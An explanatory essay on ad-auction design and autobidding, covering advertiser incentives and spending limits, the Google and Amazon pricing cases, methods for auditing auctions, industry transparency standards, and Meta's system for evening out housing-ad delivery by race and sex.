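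A platform might instead try to steer the software towards a good equilibrium. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that no efficient method can do this in every market, unless one also exists for a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. It is just as hard to decide whether a market has an equilibrium noticeably better than the guaranteed half. The proof uses ad markets that encode logic puzzles, in which a high multiplier stands for "true" and a low one for "false". Real markets may be much easier to steer than these artificial ones, but changing the price rule is the safer remedy because it raises the minimum whichever equilibrium the software reaches.

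### When misstating a target pays

So far, each advertiser has told its software the truth. Suppose a sale in the first table is worth $20 to Ash before advertising costs. If Ash sets a target of $20, it gets 30 sales worth $600 for $560 and makes $40. If it sets the target at $14, the software buys only the first two groups, and Ash makes $120 from 20 sales.

Ash gains because the target limits the average cost, while profit depends on the cost of each additional sale. A maximum bid of $20 per expected sale would also stop the software after the second group, and Ash could state it honestly. Anagnostides and colleagues cite a proof that the generalised second-price auction is truthful when the limit applies to each ad separately rather than to the average.

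An advertiser that really does want the most sales at an average of $20 has less reason to lie, but it may still gain from lying because the market can have several equilibria. If Birch states its true target, it can end up with no trail-shoe searches, as in the bad equilibrium. If it states half that target, the software values those searches at $50, but a bid of $1,000 can still win them in a good equilibrium. Birch can therefore do better by lying and reaching a good equilibrium than by telling the truth and reaching a bad one. The strictest test of honesty requires the worst result from telling the truth to be at least as good as the best result from any lie. First-price and second-price auctions both fail it.

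Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, argue that this test is too strict and instead compare worst results with worst and best with best. They show that in a second-price auction with one slot, an advertiser can't improve its worst result or its best one by understating its target. When every autobidder must use a single multiplier, they prove this only for two advertisers. The result covers advertisers with a target and no budget, so it doesn't settle the question for real search auctions, which usually sell several slots and have bidders with budgets.

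The survey describes auctions that capture all the available value from sales-maximising bidders without giving them a reason to lie, provided the auctioneer knows either their targets or their values. This is generally impossible when both are private.

A market may lose much more of its value when advertisers can't state a budget. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) studies advertisers who choose what to tell their autobidders. If they can declare a budget, the market keeps at least half its possible value in any equilibrium where each advertiser settles on one declaration. The loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers if they can state only a value per click or a target.

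Advertisers who buy on several platforms have another reason to misstate their targets. An advertiser that wants an average of $20 per sale might get sales for $10 on one platform and $28 on another. It would give the two platforms different targets, neither of them $20. *Platform Competition in the Autobidding World* (Schvartzman, Perlroth and Zhao, 2026) finds that a second-price auction can earn a platform more than a first-price auction when platforms compete, although the first-price auction earns the most when there is only one platform. Competing platforms may therefore have a commercial reason to use the format with the better record on honesty.

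### Limits that advertisers set themselves

Advertisers can't control the design of an auction, but they can choose their own limits. A target is only as reliable as the count of sales it is based on. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis reported in 2015 on experiments at eBay. When the company stopped buying ads on searches for its own name, almost all the visitors who would have clicked on them came through the unpaid results instead. Ads on other keywords brought in some new and occasional customers, but most of the money was spent on people who already shopped at eBay often, and the average return was negative.

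Those experiments predate today's autobidders, but the weakness they exposed remains if the software counts every sale that follows a click. If half of Ash's 30 sales would have happened anyway, it paid $560 for 15 extra sales, or about $37 each, while its reports showed an average of $18.67. An advertiser can check this by switching off its ads in some regions and comparing sales. A tighter target won't fix this on its own, because the cheapest sales may be the ones that would have happened without an ad.

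A budget is easier to enforce than a target because the software can stop bidding when the money runs out. A target applies to an average, and software that is still learning may overshoot it for a while. According to the survey, a campaign can also break its limits and perform badly if separate programs manage the budget and the target without enough coordination.

But a budget doesn't control what the money buys or how quickly it is spent. In April 2023 advertisers reported that Meta's system had spent their daily budgets within hours, at several times the usual price, and Meta attributed the problem to a technical fault. Others described similar bursts of spending in Meta's automated shopping campaigns in early 2024. The reports came from individual advertisers and agencies, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem was.

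Suppose Ash has a daily budget of $1,000 and normally gets 50 sales. If a fault raises prices fivefold, Ash gets only ten sales for the same money, even though the software stays within the budget. A limit of $100 an hour would leave at least $900 unspent after the first hour, which gives somebody time to notice the fault. But it would also restrict spending in a good hour, such as the start of a promotion.

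An advertiser can also set a rule that pauses a campaign when results are poor, but the rule has to allow for chance. If a click costs 40 cents and 2% of clicks lead to a sale, the average cost per sale is $20. A rule that paused the campaign after 50 clicks, or $20, without a sale would stop about 36% of campaigns that were working as intended. Waiting for 150 clicks cuts the false alarms to about 5%, but a broken campaign then wastes $60 before it stops. Sales that arrive days after the click make the choice harder.

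A rule based on price or speed of spending can trigger sooner, because the advertiser doesn't have to wait for sales. It could pause the campaign when the cost per click doubles or when a quarter of the day's budget is spent in an hour. If the platform's software enforces the rule, a fault that disrupts bidding may also disable the rule. An advertiser can run the check on a separate system, but that system still relies on the platform to report spending promptly and to pause the campaign when instructed.

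## 2018 to 2026: platforms change the price rule and courts respond

An advertiser's spending limits don't stop the platform from changing how it sets prices. A US court found that Google did this for years in ways that advertisers barely noticed, and regulators now accuse Amazon of something similar. Both cases involve reserve prices or adjustments with much the same effect.

### What a reserve price does to revenue

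Suppose two shops compete for one ad slot in a second-price auction, and each is equally likely to value a click at anything from $0 to $4. Each bids its true value, so the winner pays the lower of the two values, which averages $1.33. Then the platform sets a minimum price, or reserve, of $2. A quarter of the time neither shop reaches it and the slot stays empty. Half the time only one does, and it pays $2. In the remaining quarter both do, and the winner pays the lower bid, which then averages $2.67. The platform's average revenue per auction rises to $1.67, a gain of 25%.

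With five shops, the same reserve adds less than 1%, because competition already pushes the price above $2 in most auctions. A reserve therefore adds the most when few advertisers compete.

Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz, two of the economists who had analysed the generalised second-price auction, tested the theory of reserve prices at Yahoo in 2008. Yahoo had used a minimum of 10 cents a click for every keyword. In the experiment, several hundred thousand keywords got their own reserve prices, calculated from estimates of what advertisers would pay, while a control group kept the old minimum. Revenue rose substantially on the keywords with new reserve prices.

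With one slot for sale, an ordinary reserve doesn't penalise honest bids, but it does if the platform sets it from Ash's own earlier bids, since a high bid today would raise tomorrow's price. New England's reference levels, which partly depend on a plant's past bids, create the same kind of incentive.

### Google's unnoticed price rises

The 2024 ruling that Google had used monopoly power in search text ads described several adjustments that the company internally called pricing "knobs". One was "squashing", which narrowed the gap between the estimated click rates of the leading ad and its rivals. In the example auction for running shoes, Ash's score was 0.24 and Birch's was 0.20, and Ash paid $2.50 a click. If Google raises its click estimates for Birch and Cedar by a tenth, Birch's score becomes 0.22 and Ash pays $2.75. The ranking and Birch's price of $2.40 stay the same.

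Google also charged more for ads with extra features, such as additional links. A third adjustment sometimes swapped the top two ads at random when their scores were close, which gave the leader a reason to bid more and widen the gap. Aranyak Mehta found that a random rule can improve how ads are divided among autobidders, but Google's also raised prices.

Each rise was small. The court found that Google wanted advertisers to see the increases as ordinary fluctuations, or "noise". Suppose Birch's average cost per click moves by about 15% from day to day for ordinary reasons. To distinguish a 5% rise from that noise, Birch would need prices from roughly ten weeks before the change and ten weeks after it, and by then its rivals and the season would have changed. Five such rises would add 28% to the price.

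Google's surveys showed that advertisers noticed that prices were rising but did not think Google was responsible, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The court treated this as evidence of monopoly power, because Google had raised prices without losing customers.

### What the court ordered and what it refused

The Justice Department and the states asked for four remedies to help advertisers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) granted one of them in September 2025, ordering Google to disclose material changes to its search text ad auctions.

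The plaintiffs had wanted a monthly report on every change. Google objected that this could mean thousands of disclosures a year and might reveal trade secrets. Judge Amit Mehta (not the auction researcher) shared the concern about the burden. He told the plaintiffs and a new Technical Committee to decide which changes Google must report, and suggested "ad launches" or changes that Google expects to raise the typical advertiser's price by more than a set threshold.

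With a reporting threshold of, say, 5% on each change, Google could make ten changes of 4% each, raise prices by 48% and report none of them. A limit on the total rise over a year would prevent this, and the ruling would allow one. A threshold on each change would also depend on Google's own forecast of that change's effect on prices.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered in December, requires Google to give the plaintiffs and the committee, for each reportable change, either its public notice of the change or a reason why the public doesn't need one. The plaintiffs may challenge disclosures they consider inadequate. Google doesn't have to report auction experiments, which it usually runs on a fraction of its traffic, but it must disclose any change that results from them.

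The committee has five members. The federal government, one group of states and Google each choose one, and those three choose the other two by majority vote. Google pays for all of them. They may interview staff, copy documents and study the source code and algorithms, which gives them far more access than any advertiser has. But they may not speak publicly about the work, and their reports are confidential, so advertisers will learn only what Google publishes. In Australia's power market, by contrast, outsiders can pay to use an offline copy of the program that clears the market.

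Judge Mehta refused the other three requests, for these reasons:

| Request | What advertisers have now | Why the court refused |
|---|---|---|
| Data on each ad shown, including ads that nobody clicked | Totals for each search term, covering clicked ads | Little evidence that more detail would increase competition |
| An exact-match option with no variations | Matching that Google may widen to similar searches | Google dropped the option in 2014, and the plaintiffs didn't show a current need for it |
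| Real-time export of all campaign data | More limited reports | The case had never concerned real-time data |

The argument over exact matching was partly about autobidding. A Google executive testified that automated bids had largely removed the need for exact matching. Kinshuk Jerath, the plaintiffs' marketing expert, correctly replied that keywords decide which searches an ad may enter, while an autobidder decides how much to bid. An autobidder can make up for loose matching by bidding very little on unsuitable searches, but only if it predicts sales accurately, and on Google, the company itself often makes that prediction. Still, Jerath told the court only that an exact matching option "would be useful", and Judge Mehta wanted evidence that it would make the market more competitive.

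He also accepted that advertisers would benefit from more data. That wasn't enough, because an antitrust remedy has to restore competition, and advertisers tend to divide their spending between search engines according to market share, whatever reports they receive.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) advises the committee overseeing Google, drawing on the one that monitored Microsoft after its own antitrust case. The Microsoft committee succeeded largely because it had deep access to the company's staff and systems. The institute expects Google to exploit ambiguities in the order and to adopt designs that comply formally but work badly. Judge Mehta rejected a general ban on circumvention as too vague, but the Google committee must alert the plaintiffs if it suspects an attempt to circumvent the order.

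The work has started slowly. When Tech Policy Press's *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* was written, after a hearing in April 2026, the court had appointed the first three members but had not yet ruled on Google's request to suspend part of the judgment. By October, Google was complaining that the enforcers' proposals went beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

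Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want to stop Google sharing search ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), and Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole verdict. They have jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The European Commission sent a letter about Google's search auctions in February 2026, a step that comes well before any ruling.

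### The case against Amazon

On 31 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, and 22 states sued Amazon in federal court in Seattle. They allege that for more than seven years Amazon told advertisers it ran second-price auctions while secretly charging more. Amazon denies this, and no court has tried the allegations.

According to the complaint, Amazon sets the price in two steps. It ranks the ads by bid and relevance and calculates the generalised second-price amount. It then calculates a soft reserve, its own estimate of what the slot is worth, and raises the price towards that figure. Only the winner's own bid limits the increase:

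price = the lower of (the winner's bid) and (the higher of the second-price amount and the soft reserve)

Amazon publicly describes a similar rule. A bid must exceed a "hard reserve" to enter the auction. A winner that bids above the soft reserve pays the soft reserve, and a winner that bids below it pays its own bid.

Suppose a click is worth $3.00 to Ash, its only rival bids $1.50, and the two ads are equally relevant. The table shows what Ash pays per click if it wins.

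| Ash's bid | Second-price rule | Soft reserve of $2.50 | Soft reserve of $3.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $1.51 | $2.50 | $3.00 |
| $2.00 | $1.51 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $1.51 | $1.51 | $1.51 | $1.51 |

If Ash trusts the second-price rule, it bids $3.00, because bidding less could lose the slot without lowering the price. With the higher soft reserve, it makes nothing on the click. If Ash knew the real rule, it would try lower bids until it found the lowest one that still won, a practice advertisers call bid shading. A bid of $1.51 wins the slot for $1.51 under either soft reserve. A hard reserve of $2.50 would reject that bid, but Ash pays extra under the soft reserve only because it bids more than it needs to.

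In the earlier example of two shops with values between $0 and $4, honest bidding under a second-price rule earns the platform $1.33 on average. A first-price auction that everyone understands also earns $1.33, because in theory each shop bids half its value. If the platform charges first prices to shops that still believe they are in a second-price auction, it earns $2.67. This is the extreme case, but it shows why a platform that charges first prices would want to hide the rule.

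The complaint tracks how often advertisers paid their full bid on Sponsored Products, Amazon's largest ad format.

| Period | Alleged share of clicks charged at the full bid |
|---|---|
| Late September and October 2020 | 4% |
| 2021 | 30% to 40% |
| 2022 | 70% |
| Mid-October to November 2023 | 52% to 64% |
| 2024 | 79.1% |

The 2023 figures are lower than the 2022 figure, so either the rise wasn't steady or the figures measure slightly different things. A high share alone doesn't prove an overcharge, because an advertiser that shades its bid to $1.51 pays its full bid and loses nothing. The size of the surcharge would show how much harm there was, but it is redacted in the public version of the complaint.

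The internal documents are stronger evidence that advertisers were not shading enough. One employee wrote that many advertisers "bid far higher than what they are willing to pay" because they assumed a second-price rule. In January 2025, according to PPC Land's account of the complaint, Amazon staff estimated how much advertisers could save that year through perfect shading, but that figure is also blacked out. In February 2024, the chief executive of an advertiser asked the head of Amazon Ads whether a $5 bid would cost him $5 if his rivals bid between $1.50 and $2.00. The reply described a second-price auction, and he then bid $5 on every keyword.

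Most advertisers had only Amazon's reports, which gave totals for each keyword but never the price of a single click or the runner-up's bid. Automated bidding made prices even harder to check. Amazon's own tools can raise a bid by up to 900% for some placements, and according to an internal document from 2020, an advertiser using such tools doesn't know what bid it is entering. An autobidder may not detect the problem either. Software with a target of $3.00 a click meets it at $3.00 as well as at $1.51, so it may never try a lower bid unless it is designed to look for savings.

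According to the complaint, Amazon's auction team in effect removed a limit on the surcharge for each click on 10 December 2021, and prices jumped. Within three days, more than twenty agencies and advertisers had complained, and some said that pricing on brand names looked close to first-price. Amazon prepared an answer attributing the increase to shopping patterns around Black Friday and Cyber Monday. The complaint quotes the head of the auction team as saying that Amazon relaxed its limits when seasonal changes made the effect hard to detect. Google relied on noise in a similar way.

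### Amazon's reply

Amazon does not dispute that it uses reserves, which it calls common in the industry. It says that after it switched to ranking ads more by relevance, relevant ads began winning slots for less than the slots were worth, and that soft reserves correct this. No advertiser pays more than its bid, and the campaign setup page has described the bid as a maximum since 2018.

The company argues that nobody suffered harm:

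- The average price of a click on Sponsored Products search ads stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024, and the rate at which clicks led to sales rose 24% from 2021 to 2025.
- About 92% of the ads it selected in 2024 were not the highest bid. It estimates that ranking by relevance saved advertisers more than $8 billion from 2021 to 2025, and will bring them at least 58% more sales in 2026 than ranking by bid alone, with at least a 46% better return on spending.
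- Shoppers did not pay more. The FTC says advertisers largely passed on the cost, but Amazon replies that the complaint cites no evidence of higher consumer prices and that the FTC's own damages model assumes none.

Amazon also denies that it deceived anyone. It describes the second-price explanations as a few outdated or simplified materials that it missed in a 2018 review. Three of the training courses had a total of 1,849 enrolments, and 928 people watched one of the videos over two and a half years. Amazon says that the FTC picked stray emails out of about 1.5 million pages, and that staff often use email to test ideas they later drop. However, the complaint also lists sales presentations to companies such as Sony and Samsung, and Amazon's legal and public relations departments had approved these presentations.

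The $8 billion figure and the FTC's figure compare Amazon's prices with different baselines. Suppose Ash would have needed $3.50 to win under a ranking by bid alone, the second-price amount under Amazon's relevance ranking is $1.51, and Amazon charges $3.00. Amazon can correctly count a saving of 50 cents, and the FTC can correctly count an overcharge of $1.49. But Amazon could have ranked by relevance without adding a soft reserve, and advertisers had been told to expect the second-price amount.

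Two of Amazon's other figures fit the FTC's description of the mechanism. Amazon says average winning bids fell by half from 2019 to 2024 while the price of a click held steady after inflation. If so, the price roughly doubled as a share of the winning bid.

Amazon's best argument is that advertisers respond to results and ignore descriptions of the auction. In one study it cites, competitors' average bids fell from $15.96 to $2.74 after an advertiser stopped bidding on certain keywords. Those competitors were apparently shading their bids already, because under a second-price rule the price would have fallen even if they had left their bids unchanged. But this is one case, and bidders who watch their results closely may not represent the 500,000 or more small and medium-sized businesses that the FTC says bought these ads.

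The FTC wants a permanent injunction, and the states also want refunds and civil penalties. Because this is a deception case, they don't have to show that Amazon is a monopolist or that a remedy would increase competition. Most of the advertisers' remedies in the Google search case failed that second test.

### Display ads and the advantage of seeing other bids

In display advertising, Google ran both the software that websites use to sell their ad space and an exchange that competed to fill it. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, found that Google had illegally monopolised both markets for ads on the open web and illegally tied the two products together. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, whose state joined the case, she also found that Google's policies had reduced quality and raised prices.

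Three auction practices were central to the dispute over remedies. Under one, "first look", Google's exchange could buy a space before rival exchanges bid. If it paid $1.50 for a thousand views when a rival would have paid $2.40, the website lost 90 cents. Under another, "last look", Google's exchange saw the best rival bid before making its own. A buyer on Google's exchange willing to pay $3.00 could win at $2.01 against a rival's $2.00, although it might have bid $2.60 without that information. Rivals also had reason to bid less, because they won mainly when Google's better-informed buyers didn't want the space.

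Google's Unified Pricing Rules, introduced in 2019 when its exchange moved to first-price auctions, barred websites from setting a higher minimum price for Google than for other buyers. A website that suspected Google of buying only its most valuable views could no longer respond by raising the minimum price for Google alone.

Google (2025) offered to end the pricing rules, not to rebuild first look and last look, and to share its exchange's bids with rival software in real time, with a trustee checking compliance for three years. The Justice Department wanted a breakup. In September 2026 Judge Brinkema refused to order one and instead imposed a long list of conduct rules that limit Google's ability to favour its own exchange and the ads that run through its servers (Law360, *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*). The department welcomed the decision but left open the possibility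 of appealing the refusal (Law360, *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). By October Google was appealing, and publishers were urging a New York judge not to let that appeal delay their own trial against the company (Law360, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

Conduct rules leave Google on both sides of the auction, so someone has to keep checking that it follows them. A breakup would have removed its motive to cheat, but the separation would have been long and disruptive.

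### Has disclosure changed prices?

There is little evidence so far that it has. The first public reports on Google's search auctions depend on rules that the enforcers and the committee still had to draft in 2026, and the conduct rules for display ads are only months old.

Amazon first mentioned reserve prices on a help page on 30 October 2025, without defining them, and added in March 2026 that the price "may exceed the runner-up bid". Amazon says that after wide press coverage of its auctions, very few advertisers contacted it and their spending didn't change. That may mean they were already basing their bids on results, but total spending is a poor test of whether they changed their bids, because an advertiser that shades its bids may use the savings to buy more clicks. The help page omits the two numbers an advertiser would need, the soft reserve and the runner-up's bid. William Vickrey,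 the economist who analysed second-price auctions in 1961, recommended showing the winner the second-best bid so that it could verify the price.

Amazon's own bidding as a buyer is the clearest sign that a known price rule changes how buyers bid. According to the complaint, Amazon immediately began shading its bids aggressively when a large ad exchange moved to first-price auctions.

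## 2018 to 2026: audits of ad auctions and ad delivery

An advertiser can test a platform's account of its price rule by changing its own bids and watching the results, but this test covers only the price. Other kinds of audit are needed to show whether the platform's autobidder spends the advertiser's money well, or whether the auction and the autobidder together harm people who never bid, such as a family that never sees an ad for a flat it could have rented.

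### Testing a price rule with one's own bids

A second-price auction for a single slot is truthful, or in economists' terms incentive compatible. To test whether a platform really runs one, an advertiser looks for a bid that earns more than the honest one. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019) models a test bidder whose average profit from a bid *b* is:

u(b) = v × g(b) − p(b)

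Here *v* is the value of a click, *g(b)* is the chance that bid *b* wins, and *p(b)* is the average payment, counting a lost auction as zero. The gain from misreporting is the profit from the best possible bid minus the profit from bidding *v*. In an incentive-compatible auction, this gain is zero.

Suppose a click is worth $3.00 to Ash, every win brings a click, and the bid Ash has to beat is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $4. Ash varies its bid at random from auction to auction, so each bid level faces the same mix of rivals. The table shows its average profit per 100 auctions.

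| Ash's bid | Second-price rule | Second-price rule with a $2.50 soft reserve | First-price rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.60 | $108 | $30 | −$54 |
| $3.00 (honest) | $113 | $34 | $0 |
| $2.40 | $108 | $36 | $36 |
| $1.50 | $84 | $56 | $56 |

Under the second-price rule, no other bid earns more than the honest one. Under a soft reserve like the one in the Amazon complaint, halving the bid earns Ash $22 more. A 20% cut earns only $2 more, which ordinary variation could easily hide, so Ash has to test deep cuts. If the auction does follow the second-price rule, those cuts cost Ash a quarter of its profit on the auctions used for the test.

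A platform can also run an honest auction each time and still use today's bids to set tomorrow's reserve price. In *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, Lahaie, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2018) worked out how a buyer could detect this and found that the obvious experiment fails. If the platform sets one reserve for each website and the buyer raises a random half of its bids on a site, the reserve rises for both halves and the comparison shows no difference. The buyer has to raise all its bids on some sites and lower all of them on others, so it has to guess how the platform groups its auctions.

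In *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, Deng and Lahaie (2019) split the check for dynamic incentive compatibility into two tests that can run on the same traffic. One checks whether honest bidding is best within each auction, and the other whether a buyer's profit today depends on its earlier bids. On data from a large ad exchange, the tests could detect first-price and second-price rules combined with changing reserve prices.

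Platforms can run a similar check on their own records. *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) studies a system in which a model shortlists ads before the auction itself. The researchers sampled 1,000 logged auctions, multiplied an ad's bid by each of ten factors from 0.2 to 2, and checked that an ad shortlisted at one bid was also shortlisted at every higher bid. Failures were rare enough that the researchers reported them per 100,000 tests. An outsider can't repeat this check without the platform's logs and a copy of its software.

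### What a bid test misses

The test shows whether a bidder can gain by bidding below their value, not whether the price is fair. If Google raises its estimate of how often people click on a rival's ad, Ash pays more per click, but in a single-slot auction Ash still does best by bidding truthfully. A platform could raise an ordinary reserve price every month and pass the test each time.

Bidders can also gain by misreporting in an honest auction. In the earlier generalised second-price example, Ash earned $70 more by cutting its bid and dropping to the lower slot, even though the search engine followed its stated rule. When a page has several slots, a tester therefore can't tell whether a gain from misreporting indicates deception without knowing how large the gain should be under the stated rule.

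The method also assumes that every auction in the test comes from the same stable pool. That assumption fails if a rival's autobidder reacts to Ash's changes.

The practical obstacle is that Ash needs to choose its own bids and see the price of each click, a price Amazon allegedly never reported. If the platform's autobidder sets the bids, Ash can vary only its budget or target. Even that may mislead it. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) shows that understating either one can pay off in an honest second-price auction.

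### Who checks the autobidder

The most direct audit of an autobidder is an experiment like eBay's, which compared sales with and without the ads. No regulator or academic team appears to have published a randomised test of this kind on Google's Performance Max or Meta's automated shopping campaigns. Most of the available evidence comes from the platforms and from firms that sell campaign management or measurement.

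Small advertisers would struggle to measure whether their own ads work. Suppose 1% of people buy from an advertiser, Ash, without seeing an ad and 1.05% buy after seeing one. If Ash shows ads to 100,000 people and withholds them from another 100,000, it should expect 1,050 sales in the first group and 1,000 in the second, but chance alone often produces a gap that large. To detect the difference reliably, Ash would need about 640,000 people in each group. A platform could get an answer quickly by pooling data from thousands of advertisers, but it has a conflict of interest because it sells the ads being tested.

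Advertisers can't get the missing information from their reports either. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Meta's software sets the bid, the estimated chance that a user responds and the ad's quality score. Meta doesn't tell the advertiser what it bid for each user or what each user cost.

Meta has also removed a control that advertisers could have used to run their own comparisons. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements*, brands can no longer choose which of Meta's apps carry their ads, so they can't switch one off and see whether sales fall. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, reports that Meta's new terms make advertisers solely responsible for the changes its AI makes to their ads.

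### Standards written by the industry

The Media Rating Council, a self-regulatory body for the US advertising industry, has tried to get auctioneers to disclose more. *Advertisers push for transparency standards in ad sales* (Coffee, 2025) reports the council's estimate that 80% of digital ad sales happen in "closed loop" auctions run by a single company. The council published a draft of its *MRC Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* in September 2025. The advertising group Omnicom led the work with the main associations of advertisers and agencies.

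The final MRC standards came out on 29 January 2026 and cover search, social media, online shops and streaming television. TV Technology's *MRC Issues Final Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* describes them as a baseline for disclosing how an auction scores bids, sets prices, uses reserves and changes over time. Google's squashing and Amazon's soft reserves both fall under those headings.

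Auctioneers do not have to comply, however. Google declined to join the working group, while Meta and Amazon took part, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in MediaPost's *An Industry Push For Ad Auction Transparency Standards*. In October 2025, the watchdog Check My Ads Institute objected that the council's members could write the standard, vote on it and then receive accreditation under it. It also thought the draft was more lenient towards companies that run closed-loop auctions (PPC Land summarises its comments). These objections are serious because those companies have the most to disclose. The council seems to have changed little in response, since MediaPost's *Going, Going, Gone* says that the final text effectively ratifies the draft. By contrast, the technical committee that oversees Google's search auctions is backed by a court order and can read the source code.

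IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, published a set of auction definitions for comment in January 2026 and released the final version after the comment period closed in late February. The Media Rating Council's working group had asked for common terms (PPC Land, 2026). Shared definitions make it harder for a platform to call its auction second-price and mean something else, but they don't provide the data needed to check the claim.

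### How an auction can sort people by race

Housing ads could reach a racially skewed audience even if neither the advertiser nor the platform intended it. Suppose a landlord will pay $2 for a click, and Meta's software predicts that 2% of one group of users will click and 1% of another. Leaving aside the quality score, the ad is worth 4 cents per view for the first group and 2 cents for the second. If a typical rival ad is worth 3 cents, the landlord's ad wins most auctions for the first group and few for the second. If the groups differ in race, the ad reaches mostly people of one race, although the landlord asked to reach everyone.

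Ali and colleagues showed such skews in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They ran ads for houses and rented flats in North Carolina, implying different prices through the wording and pictures, alongside a generic ad that linked to Google's home page. Some of the housing ads reached audiences that were more than 72% Black, about the same as the generic ad, while others reached audiences that were as little as 51% Black. Because the researchers kept the targeting the same, competition from other advertisers could not explain the whole gap, so the content of the ads must have mattered. They did not establish which feature of the content caused the gap, or how typical their ads were of housing ads.

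In June 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that Meta intentionally classified users by protected characteristics such as race and that its algorithms affected groups differently. The two sides settled within a week. According to the department's case summary, Meta paid $115,054, the most the law then allowed, stopped using a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing ads, and agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options related to protected characteristics. It also had to build a system to even out ad delivery.

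### Changing bids to even out an audience

Meta called it the Variance Reduction System (VRS). For each housing ad, the software compares two sets of shares. One is each group's share of all the ad views that went, in the previous 30 days, to users who fit the advertiser's targeting. The other is the group's share of views of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

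If men and women each make up half of the eligible views and 62% of the ad's views go to women, the variance is ½ × (12% + 12%), or 12%. Meta would have to move 12% of the ad's total views from women to men to close the gap.

The software then multiplies the landlord's bid up or down for particular viewers. In the example above, a multiplier of 1.6 lifts the ad's value for the second group from 2 cents to 3.2 cents, enough to beat the rival. The bidding model receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance reading, but never the viewer's race or sex, and predicts whether a higher or a lower bid would narrow the gap. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes only to calculate the totals, and adds random noise to protect privacy. Mitigation in power markets also overrides bids automatically, but the seller there can find out that it happened, while a landlord gets no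 information about the multiplier.

In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on the shares of housing ads that had to stay within variances of 10% and 5%. These targets rose in stages. The table lists the targets for ads with at least 300 views and the results verified by the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse.

| | Early target | Result then | Final target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
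|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 84.8% | 93.5% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.4% | 86.7% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Race, within 10% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Race, within 5% | 52.6% | 57.6% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, including slightly stricter ones for ads with more than 1,000 views. But the early results in the table, from a Guidehouse report, already matched or beat the final targets, so the later stage required almost no further improvement.

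### What the reviewer could see

Meta proposed and pays Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got identical figures. This rules out arithmetic errors but can't show whether the totals were right. Guidehouse had no records of individual users, so it tested Meta's sampling and race estimates on artificial data. The results were sensitive to how certain Meta had to be before assigning a race, and Guidehouse accepted Meta's 50% threshold as standard practice.

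The reviews found one fault, in the samples of about 6,000 users that Meta uses to measure each ad's eligible audience. Guidehouse reported in March 2024 that only 90% of samples in late 2023 contained at least three-quarters of the users Meta had requested. It calculated that the shortfall was too small to have changed a result from fail to pass.

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran two copies of the same ad for a day each, with a $20 budget per copy, and labelled one as a housing ad to switch VRS on. To avoid breaking Meta's rules, they used ads that weren't for housing, such as ads for a hair product, golf and university courses. They drew the audiences from North Carolina voter records and balanced them by race and sex, which let them infer race from viewers' locations. They ran 36 pairs of ads, half to measure race and half to measure sex.

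In all 18 pairs, variance by race was above 10% for the ad without VRS and below 10% for the ad with it. It was below 5% for 15 of the ads with VRS. Variance by sex was mostly small with or without VRS. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the VRS ads themselves, which makes those ads look closer to the eligible shares than they may have been. Still, delivery clustered tightly for the ads with VRS and not for the ads without it, so the system clearly changed delivery.

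VRS shifted delivery at the advertisers' expense. The VRS copies reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair product, which the researchers expected to skew towards Black women, both groups being compared saw less of the ad. Critics call this levelling down, because the gap narrows without anyone gaining. The paper also tested splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost. The lower reach and higher cost under VRS therefore came from Meta's design, not from the goal of narrowing the gap.

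The targets allow other weak results. They count views, so an ad shown once each to 1,000 men and ten times each to 100 women passes as balanced. They also count every ad equally, and the 81% target for larger ads lets Meta leave 19% of them above the race limit. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, chosen because Meta publishes data on them, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. The paper doesn't show that Meta exempted its biggest customers, but the settlement didn't require a check for this, which a reviewer could do easily.

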